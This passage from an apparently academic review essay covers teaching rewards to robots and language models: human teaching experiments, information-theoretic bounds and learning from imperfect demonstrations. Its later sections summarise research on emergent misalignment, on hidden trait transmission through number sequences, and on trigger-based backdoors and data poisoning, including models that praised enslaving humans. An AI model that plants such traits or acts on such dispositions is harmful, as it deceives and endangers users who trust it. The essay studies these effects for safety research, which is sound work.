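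None of the 31 people started near the boundary. Twenty started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with another object. On average, people used about eight cards. Khan and colleagues sorted the sequences into three strategies. Fourteen people started with extreme examples of both graspable and ungraspable objects and moved toward the boundary, fourteen worked from one end of the scale toward the other, and three showed only graspable objects. Those three were all in a group that could explain its choices to the robot in ordinary language, so they may have felt they had already described the rule.

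When asked why they had not started at the boundary, most participants said they wanted to give clear examples first. Khan and colleagues argue that this can be rational if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Suppose each object has d features, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true boundary is at ½ on the first. The learner pays attention to one feature at a time and picks a threshold rule at random from those that fit the examples. After a positive example at a and a negative one at b, its expected error rate is

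[(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)],

where c is the sum of the differences between the two objects on the irrelevant features. Any rule about an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, and larger differences leave room for more such rules. If the teacher ignores these features, they differ by one third on average, so c is about 3 when there are ten features.

In that case, a pair right at the boundary leaves the learner with almost only rules about irrelevant features, and the learner's expected error is 50%, no better than guessing. The most extreme pair, at 1 and 0, gives an error of 44%, and the best pair is close to the extreme one, at 0.94 and 0.06. If graspability is the only feature, c is zero and the boundary pair works better. It reduces the error to almost nothing, while the extreme pair leaves it at 25%.

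The learner can soon eliminate rules about irrelevant features, because a random feature rarely separates several positive examples from several negative ones. The best examples therefore move toward the boundary. With ten features and typical values of c, the best positive example is at 0.94 in the first pair, then at 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61 in the next three. Participants who started at the extremes moved inward in a broadly similar way.

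The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Khan and colleagues developed it after seeing the data, and it accounts for the fourteen people who started at both extremes but not the fourteen who worked along the scale. Its clearest prediction is that people will start at the boundary when objects differ in only one way, but Khan and colleagues left that test for a later study. The model also assumes that the teacher doesn't control the irrelevant features. A teacher who can find two objects that differ only in graspability makes c almost zero, and should then start at the boundary. Lee and colleagues did something similar with human learners by making consecutive scenes look alike.

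### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Cakmak and Lopes made the most direct comparison for rewards. They asked 80 crowdworkers to teach one of the four navigation tasks on which they had tested their volume algorithm. The instructions described a robot on a foreign planet and explained the reward in words, for example that dark areas use ten times as much battery as light ones. When a participant clicked on a square, the interface drew the optimal path from there, and the participant could submit this path or try another square. Participants therefore chose only the starting square and could not demonstrate a wrong move, unlike people who guide a real robot.

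All participants knew that the person who trained the best learner with the fewest examples would win $4. The natural group was asked only to choose the most informative paths. The guided group also read that a good path lets the robot see every type of terrain and shows what to do when several options are almost equally good. This advice was the same for all four tasks. Each group had ten people per task.

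| Task | Optimal teachers, natural | Optimal teachers, guided | Uncertainty, natural | Uncertainty, guided | Lowest possible uncertainty | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two terrains with equal costs | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2. Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | below 0.05 |
| 3. Two equally valuable targets | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
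| 4. One target worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.06 |

Uncertainty here is the fraction of random reward weights that still fit the demonstrations, and the p-values compare the two groups' average uncertainty. In total, 5 of 40 people taught optimally without guidance and 17 of 40 with it. If guidance had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

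The results for individual tasks are less certain. The paper's text reports a statistically significant effect only in Task 3, but its table shows one only in Task 2. The test statistics match the table, so the text is probably wrong. The table also seems to contain an error, because its standard deviation of 0.04 for the guided group in Task 1 is impossible if four of the ten people reached 0.16 and the average was 0.31.

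In Task 2, the improvement came almost entirely from the four people who found the best starting point. If those four reached 0.0006, the other six guided teachers must have averaged about 0.50, hardly better than the natural group's 0.54. Three of the six demonstrated paths through the junction where the robot must choose between the short dark route and the long light one. Cakmak and Lopes consider these paths relatively informative, but these demonstrations can't have lowered the six teachers' average much.

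The five people who taught optimally without guidance seem to have understood what they were doing. One said they tried to include "as many crossroads as possible." Others had reasonable ideas that didn't work. In Tasks 2 and 4, some assumed the longest path would be the most informative. In Tasks 1 and 2, some started very close to the goal, where the robot had nothing left to decide. In Task 4, some tried to include obstacles. Tasks 3 and 4 allowed several demonstrations, but some people gave too few.

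These figures don't show how well a robot would have behaved after each lesson, because the remaining volume doesn't measure policy loss. The table also compares people's demonstrations with the optimum but not with demonstrations from randomly chosen starting points, so it doesn't show how much people's judgment contributed.

### Showing a task and doing it

Ho and colleagues instead asked whether people who are trying to teach give more informative demonstrations than people who are just doing the task. The answer could be yes even if hardly anyone teaches optimally.

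In this model of teaching, the learner assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and uses Bayes' rule to get a probability P(R | j) for each reward R after seeing a trajectory j. The teacher then chooses trajectories in proportion to P(R | j)^α, with R set to the true reward. A larger α makes the teacher more selective. Similarly, 2, 18 and 202 teach someone what an even number is better than 2, 2 and 2 do, because they rule out more other possibilities, even though both sets are correct.

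In the first experiment, 59 crowdworkers moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The other group, the teachers, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing only their path. Any path that ends at a goal identifies it, but some paths make the goal clear earlier. For example, someone heading for the upper right corner can go right first, which could also lead to the lower right corner, or go up first, which makes the lower right corner less likely. Teachers took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group. Teachers also swerved more often on their way to the lower right corner, which the model had not predicted.

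The second experiment, which Milli and Dragan later reanalyzed, used colored tiles that were either safe or lost points. The teaching group walked over a greater variety of safe colors than the group just doing the task, and stayed on them even when they could have used white tiles, which everyone knew were safe. They also stepped back and forth between colors, making an average of 1.38 returns to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for the other group. The two groups won about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty.

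When steps carry a penalty, such gestures can mislead a learner that expects optimal behavior. Suppose a teacher in the six-cell grid bumps into the wall at the top right to draw attention to the choice there, and then takes the detour. A learner that assumes both actions are optimal infers from the bump that white cells carry no penalty, and from the next move that they carry no reward. It concludes that the white weight is zero, which rules out the true reward.

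Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that does not account for teaching. It recovered the reward weights more accurately from the teaching group's paths than from the other group's, so people's attempts to teach can help even a literal learner. They report the size of this gain only in a graph.

Ho and colleagues did not work out the smallest teaching set for their grids, so we don't know how close their participants came to it. Cakmak and Lopes had no group that did the task without trying to teach, since even their natural group was trying to be informative. Together, the studies suggest that people adjust their behavior to teach but often miss the most informative demonstrations.

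### Helping people teach

Teaching guidance works only if someone already knows what a good example looks like. In more recent studies, the learner gives the teacher feedback on what it still needs to learn.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from a problem that optimal teachers don't have. Someone who is showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or whether the person just wasn't paying attention to it. In their model, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

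exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory and βᵢ is the attention the person pays to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of the weight wᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names such a feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

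In a study by Merker and colleagues, twelve people taught a real robot arm by guiding it by hand. Before asking for three more demonstrations, the robot either gave no information, performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers made sure that it always named the right feature. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. In the other two conditions, the learned reward got worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

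However, the robot also interpreted the demonstrations differently in the successful condition. Because it had directed people's attention to one feature, it treated their new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The benefit therefore seems to depend largely on the robot having information about what people were trying to show. Naming the feature still changed what people did, as most reported emphasizing it, whereas people who had only watched the robot often misjudged what it was unsure about.

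In Mirenzi and Admoni's table-setting study, the robot's statements about its understanding helped people a little. Participants also completed rounds in which the robot picked the comparisons, but the paper doesn't analyze those rounds, so it is still unclear whether people, like the simulated teachers, choose better comparisons than the robot would.

People may not make full use of information about the learner. In a task where teachers guided a learner through a network of rewarding paths, Ho found that they combined reasoning about what that learner knew with simple rules of thumb. The teachers who reasoned about the learner were the most effective.

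An optimal set of demonstrations is also a benchmark for only one of the ways people would choose to teach. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts the methods that people suggested for teaching robots into five groups: demonstrating, praising or criticizing the robot, correcting its attempts, giving it information such as a map or a goal, and watching to see whether it can manage alone.

### What the experiments cover

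Most of these teachers were crowdworkers who spent a short time on an unfamiliar task. The groups were often small, with ten people per condition in Cakmak and Lopes's study. The sequential tasks were mostly small grids with a few features. Merker and colleagues used a physical robot, but their task had only four objectives.

In all the reward experiments, the researchers also gave participants the reward function to teach. Participants read how much battery each terrain used or which colors were safe, or saw a picture of the correct table setting. Merker and colleagues listed the four objectives and repeated them before each condition. The learner used the features in these descriptions, so participants did not have to work out what they cared about or whether the learner could represent it. A person teaching a robot their own preferences would have to do both before choosing demonstrations.

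## Do small teaching sets mean that values can be conveyed to AI with little data?

The case for yes starts with how little data the examples so far needed. One trajectory teaches the right behavior everywhere in the six-cell grid, two boards teach the diamond game, and about 17 state-action pairs teach nearly perfect behavior in a grid of 81 cells. Human values are far more complicated than these rewards, but a learner trained on much of what people have written may already have concepts such as harm, honesty and consent. The teacher would then only have to show how these trade off against one another, and a few demonstrations of hard choices might be enough.

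This argument assumes that the teacher knows the reward, can work out optimal behavior, and knows how the learner draws conclusions. It also assumes that the learner's features can express the reward, and that the demonstrations contain no errors and cover the situations in which the learner will act. Even if all of this is true, there is a limit to what a short lesson can convey.

### A counting bound

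An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |S||A| possible state-action pairs, so there are (|S||A|)^m different sequences of m pairs. A learner that draws one conclusion from each sequence can reach at most that many conclusions. To be able to teach any of N reward classes, where each class contains the rewards that lead to the same behavior, a teacher therefore needs

m ≥ log N / log(|S||A|).

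With 81 states and four actions, there are 324 possible state-action pairs. Two pairs can form 104,976 sequences and three can form about 34 million, so distinguishing a million reward classes takes at least three pairs. This limit applies to any coding scheme because it depends only on how many different messages the teacher can send. A teacher who relies on evidence may need many more pairs. For example, if the learner considers all 4⁸¹ policies in this grid possible, the bound is 20 pairs, but a teacher whose examples must rule out every alternative has to show the best action in all 81 states.

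A trajectory can carry more information than a pair. If the outcome of every action is certain, there are up to 81 × 4²⁰, or about 90 trillion, trajectories of 20 steps, so the bound allows a single trajectory to identify any one of a million reward classes.

Because the bound is logarithmic, squaring the number of possible rewards, N, only doubles the minimum. This supports the view that values can be conveyed with little data, but N counts only the rewards that the learner already considers possible, and a short lesson always relies on such existing hypotheses. Three pairs carry about 25 bits, which is enough to identify one reward among a million candidates but not to specify the candidates themselves. In the six-cell grid, one trajectory is enough because the learner already assumes that only the color of a cell matters.

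### Demonstrations that nobody chose

The same logarithm appears even when no teacher selects the examples. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider a learner that answers questions with many correct answers, such as requests for a mathematical proof. After each attempt, the learner sees one correct answer, which may look nothing like its own, and never finds out whether its own was right. It knows only that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a finite class.

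Their algorithm gives every rule in the class a weight of 1. The learner picks the answer with the most total weight. After seeing the demonstration, it sets the weight of every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer to zero, and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrated one. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake, so with |R| rules in the class, M mistakes require 2^M ≤ |R|. A learner with a million possible rules therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, whereas it could make almost 500,000 with a simple majority vote among the surviving rules.

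If the questions come at random from one distribution and all the demonstrations are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate after m demonstrations is at most

(16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m.

For a million rules, about 2,650 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence and an error rate of 10%. For a trillion rules, about 4,860 are enough. The number of demonstrations therefore grows slowly even when they aren't chosen well. The 2,650 should not be compared with the three pairs in the grid to measure how many demonstrations choosing saves, because 2,650 is enough for any class of a million rules, while three is a minimum that may not be achievable.

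The guarantee is useful only when the class is small. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the logarithm of the class size as the number of parameters in a reward model. For a model with a billion 32-bit parameters, the formula gives about 3.5 trillion demonstrations. Neural networks often learn from far less data than such worst-case formulas require, but the size of the class doesn't explain why.

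Standard fine-tuning, which makes the demonstrated answers as likely as possible, lacks this guarantee. Suppose one rule accepts only the answer 0, another accepts both 0 and 1, and every demonstrated answer is 0. A policy that answers 0 to the questions it has seen and 1 to all others fits the data perfectly, even if 1 is always wrong.

### Does the teacher know the reward?

SCOT and most of the other teaching algorithms start from the true reward weights. A teacher who has these weights could give them directly to a machine that uses the same features, which in the six-cell grid means sending two numbers. So the teachers who can find the smallest teaching sets are mostly those with little need for demonstrations. Someone who can only demonstrate good behavior, like Abbeel and Ng with driving, can't be sure of finding the smallest set.

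Such a person can still teach. Joshi and colleagues show that correct demonstrations are enough if the learner starts with a small class of rewards. But the teacher can then no longer be sure that a few demonstrations will be enough. The teacher also has to be able to act well. When the demonstrations are imperfect, Joshi and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, and the data needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. That would be disappointing in tasks where people want a machine because they don't know the best action themselves.

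### Can the learner's features express it?

If the learner's features leave out something the teacher cares about, more demonstrations may not help, a problem that teaching risk formalizes. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can learn the features, and that robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's behavior and ask about what is missing. A large language model may already have features for most of what people care about.

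However, every extra feature also adds hypotheses. Suppose a learner has 1,000 features, and the teacher may like, dislike or be indifferent to each. Identifying one combination takes about 1,585 bits, not counting how strongly the teacher feels. If the learner correctly assumes that only three features matter, about 30 bits are enough. A short lesson can therefore work with a rich set of features only if the learner also has good expectations about which of them matter. A learner that wrongly expects three features to matter can misread even perfect demonstrations from a teacher who cares about four.

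### What if the teacher makes mistakes?

People's demonstrations are often far from optimal. A softmax model can account for random slips, but many human errors are systematic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer when it doesn't know how rational the person is. It describes a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. It assumes the learner already knows what the person would do in every state, so more demonstrations would give the learner no new information.

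They prove that every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner always produces that policy from that reward. In the six-cell grid, a person who takes the detour may dislike the shaded cell and plan well, like the shaded cell and always choose the worst plan, or have no preferences and follow a fixed route. Watching the person in other environments would not show which explanation is right, since the same three kinds of explanation would be available there.

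Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to produce the person's policy, and describing that policy as a fixed route followed without preferences takes only a few extra instructions. This empty explanation is therefore close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little extra code, so simplicity can't separate a reward from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic explanation is longer than the empty ones because it has to include the details of human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

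The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. A more practical objection is that people work out each other's wishes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Teaching theory also makes such an assumption, that the teacher acts optimally or nearly so, and the lessons can be short only because the learner starts with it.

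Kim and colleagues show that a weaker assumption can work. Their learner watches several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how much value they lose, and keeps every reward function under which all of them stay within their limits. Suppose the learner in the six-cell grid knows that a white cell has a penalty of 1, and a demonstrator wrongly cuts through the shaded cell from the top right, losing 1.3 in value. A learner that assumes this is optimal rules out the true reward. If the declared limit is 1.5, the learner keeps the true reward and concludes that the shaded cell's penalty is at most about 4.2. Seeing the optimal detour would not have given it any upper bound on that penalty.

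In a test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Kim and colleagues used the learned reward to score the truly optimal behavior and measured how far it fell below the highest possible score. The gap dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while under maximum-entropy IRL it stayed at about 0.55. They also trained a small language model on calculations that required five tools, using demonstrators who were each competent with one tool. The model ranked the optimal answer above a slightly wrong one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

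This is only a partial answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because the declared limits are themselves normative assumptions. A limit set too low can exclude the true reward. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting them while monitoring performance on validation data, but this requires someone who can judge that performance. The amount of data was not small either. Each demonstrator in the grid gave 100 trajectories, so the best result took 2,000.

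### Can the teacher predict what the learner will conclude?

A teaching set that is optimal for one learner can be poor for another, as SCOT's demonstrations were for a gradient learner. A teacher can avoid this by using examples that work for every consistent learner, or by watching the learner and correcting it. Both remedies assume that examples affect the learner only through what they show, but neural networks can also pick up other things from them.

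In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second model on these sequences, the share of its answers that named the owl as its favorite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. In another test, the first model had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A second model fine-tuned on the filtered output still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls.

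This resembles a coding trick in which the shared starting weights serve as the codebook, although nobody agreed on a code. The numbers give no evidence about owls that a person could recognize, and the effect appeared only when the two models had the same or closely matched starting weights. Cloud and colleagues prove that if two networks start out the same and the first takes a small training step, a small step by the second to imitate the first's outputs on any data can't move it in the opposite direction, and almost always moves it partly in the same direction. A teacher who checks only what the examples mean to a person can therefore miss some of what they teach.

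### Do the lessons cover the situations of use?

Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a learner with a reward that fails in another. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee is also limited to new questions from the same distribution as the old ones.

The best argument that they do is that a reward applies even to situations that no demonstration included, and a few well-designed environments can reveal much about it. In Amin and Singh's setting, a teacher who knows the reward needs only four. But those environments rearrange a fixed set of states, so they can't reveal the value of a state outside that set. The learner has to infer that value from the state's features and its own prior expectations. An AI system that works in many fields will regularly encounter such states.

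### What small data sets do to language models

Language models have a great many hypotheses to choose among, and researchers have changed their behavior with small data sets. *LIMA* (2023) used 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. It explains this result with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. On this account, the examples selected a way of responding that was already available. The examples were also designed to have a consistent style, so their success is weak evidence about whether small data sets can convey values. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites later work as showing that much of the difference between pretrained and aligned models lies in a narrow range of stylistic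 words, but its own results suggest that reasoning may be less superficial.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 545 characters of plain text, raised a pretrained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from below 30% to 72.2%. The short program worked because pretraining had already supplied the ability. For another model, the best accuracy they could reach with any program was 67.6% after pretraining and 1.1% before it.

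These lengths describe the finished program and leave out the data and computation used to find it. Optimal teaching sets look small for a similar reason, since their size leaves out the work the teacher did to choose the examples. Some tasks also needed much longer programs. The best scores on following instructions required a little over a megabyte. None of the tasks tested values, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues call models "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid implying otherwise.

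The clearest evidence that narrow data can change something like values is an unexpected result first reported in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for or pointed out. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and offered harmful advice. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The broad effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class.

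The code contains no arguments for enslaving anyone, so it can't have conveyed that view. It seems more likely that the code selected a character the model could already imitate, one that harms people who trust it. Betley and colleagues also found broad misalignment in a pretrained model that had no alignment training, so the effect doesn't require such training.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this explanation more directly on a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the model's internal activity when prompts described a speaker as reckless or as careful, keeping the speaker's words identical. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking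 random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence for selection in that model. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it did not isolate the broad effect. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already had alignment training, so their origin is unclear. The answers of Nadaf's own fine-tuned models also did not show the contrast between insecure and educational code, since educational code led to at least as much misalignment as insecure code.

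Other results fit the same explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a direction for honesty taken from an aligned model reduced the rate of misaligned answers in a narrowly fine-tuned copy from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so the old disposition had not disappeared. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), earlier work found that training on data as harmless as outdated names for birds could also shift a model's apparent identity.

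Researchers disagree about how reliably this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent broad misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and in most cases stopping the training early prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their training runs that early stopping would not be a simple solution. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment but found that a reported quick fix, a little fine-tuning on good examples, mostly stopped working after controlling for response length. Small data sets clearly can have broad effects, but it is hard to know in advance which model will show them or which property of the data is responsible.

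None of these experiments shows a small data set giving a model a value that it could not already represent. It is reasonable to hope that a small data set can select good values if they are among the model's existing dispositions, but the examples must also rule out the other dispositions. The 6,000 coding tasks fit both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless and a model that is malicious in general, so the result depended on which was easier for the model to learn. Teaching good values poses the same problem, because a thousand polite and helpful answers fit both an assistant that cares about people and one that only cares about seeming to.

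An attacker could also use a small teaching set to poison a model. If three pairs are enough to teach any of a million rewards, three pairs are enough to teach the worst one. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, which makes tampering harder to notice. Cloud and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant traits in text that developers collect from the web, and filtering that text for harmful content might not remove those traits.

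### How short a test can be

A short lesson can go wrong in many ways, so the teacher needs to check the result. Brown and colleagues worked out how many questions a tester needs to confirm that a robot's behavior is optimal under the tester's reward. The number depends on what the tester can ask for. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

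| What the robot reveals | Questions needed for certainty |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a given state | At most k |
| The value it assigns to states and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | 2 in an example with an island, water and a goal |
| Which action it takes in a given state | No number is enough |

In the six-cell grid, two comparisons would be enough to test the robot. It must prefer leaving promptly to bumping into a wall first, and it must prefer the detour to the straight route from the top right. Asking the robot for actions is less certain, because it might act differently the next time. For example, a robot with weights of 0 for white cells and −1 for shaded ones chooses at random among tied actions, so it could pass a test that asks only once about the move from the top right.

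Testing a robot can take fewer environments than learning a reward. Suppose a tester can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it. Brown and colleagues prove that this tester needs only two environments to check whether the robot's loss would stay below a chosen limit in every environment with the same states and the same reward. That number does not grow with the number of states, unlike in Amin and Singh's method for learning an unknown reward.

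All these results require a tester who knows the reward. Brown and colleagues also tried a driving task in which the tester could only say which of two trajectories was better. They collected up to 100 such judgments from a simulated person, estimated the reward and removed redundant questions. One of the resulting tests had six questions and classified every reward in the evaluation correctly, but building it took many more than six judgments. In a pilot study with judgments from real people, the accuracy was 72%.

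The certainty in the table also depends on the robot having a reward in the shared features, and on its answers and actions both following from that reward. Nobody can yet assume this of language models, and testers rely mostly on sampling what the models do. Some of Betley and colleagues' models seemed fine when answering ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and 13 data sets, reports that two models can give misaligned answers at the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions and still be misaligned in entirely different ways.
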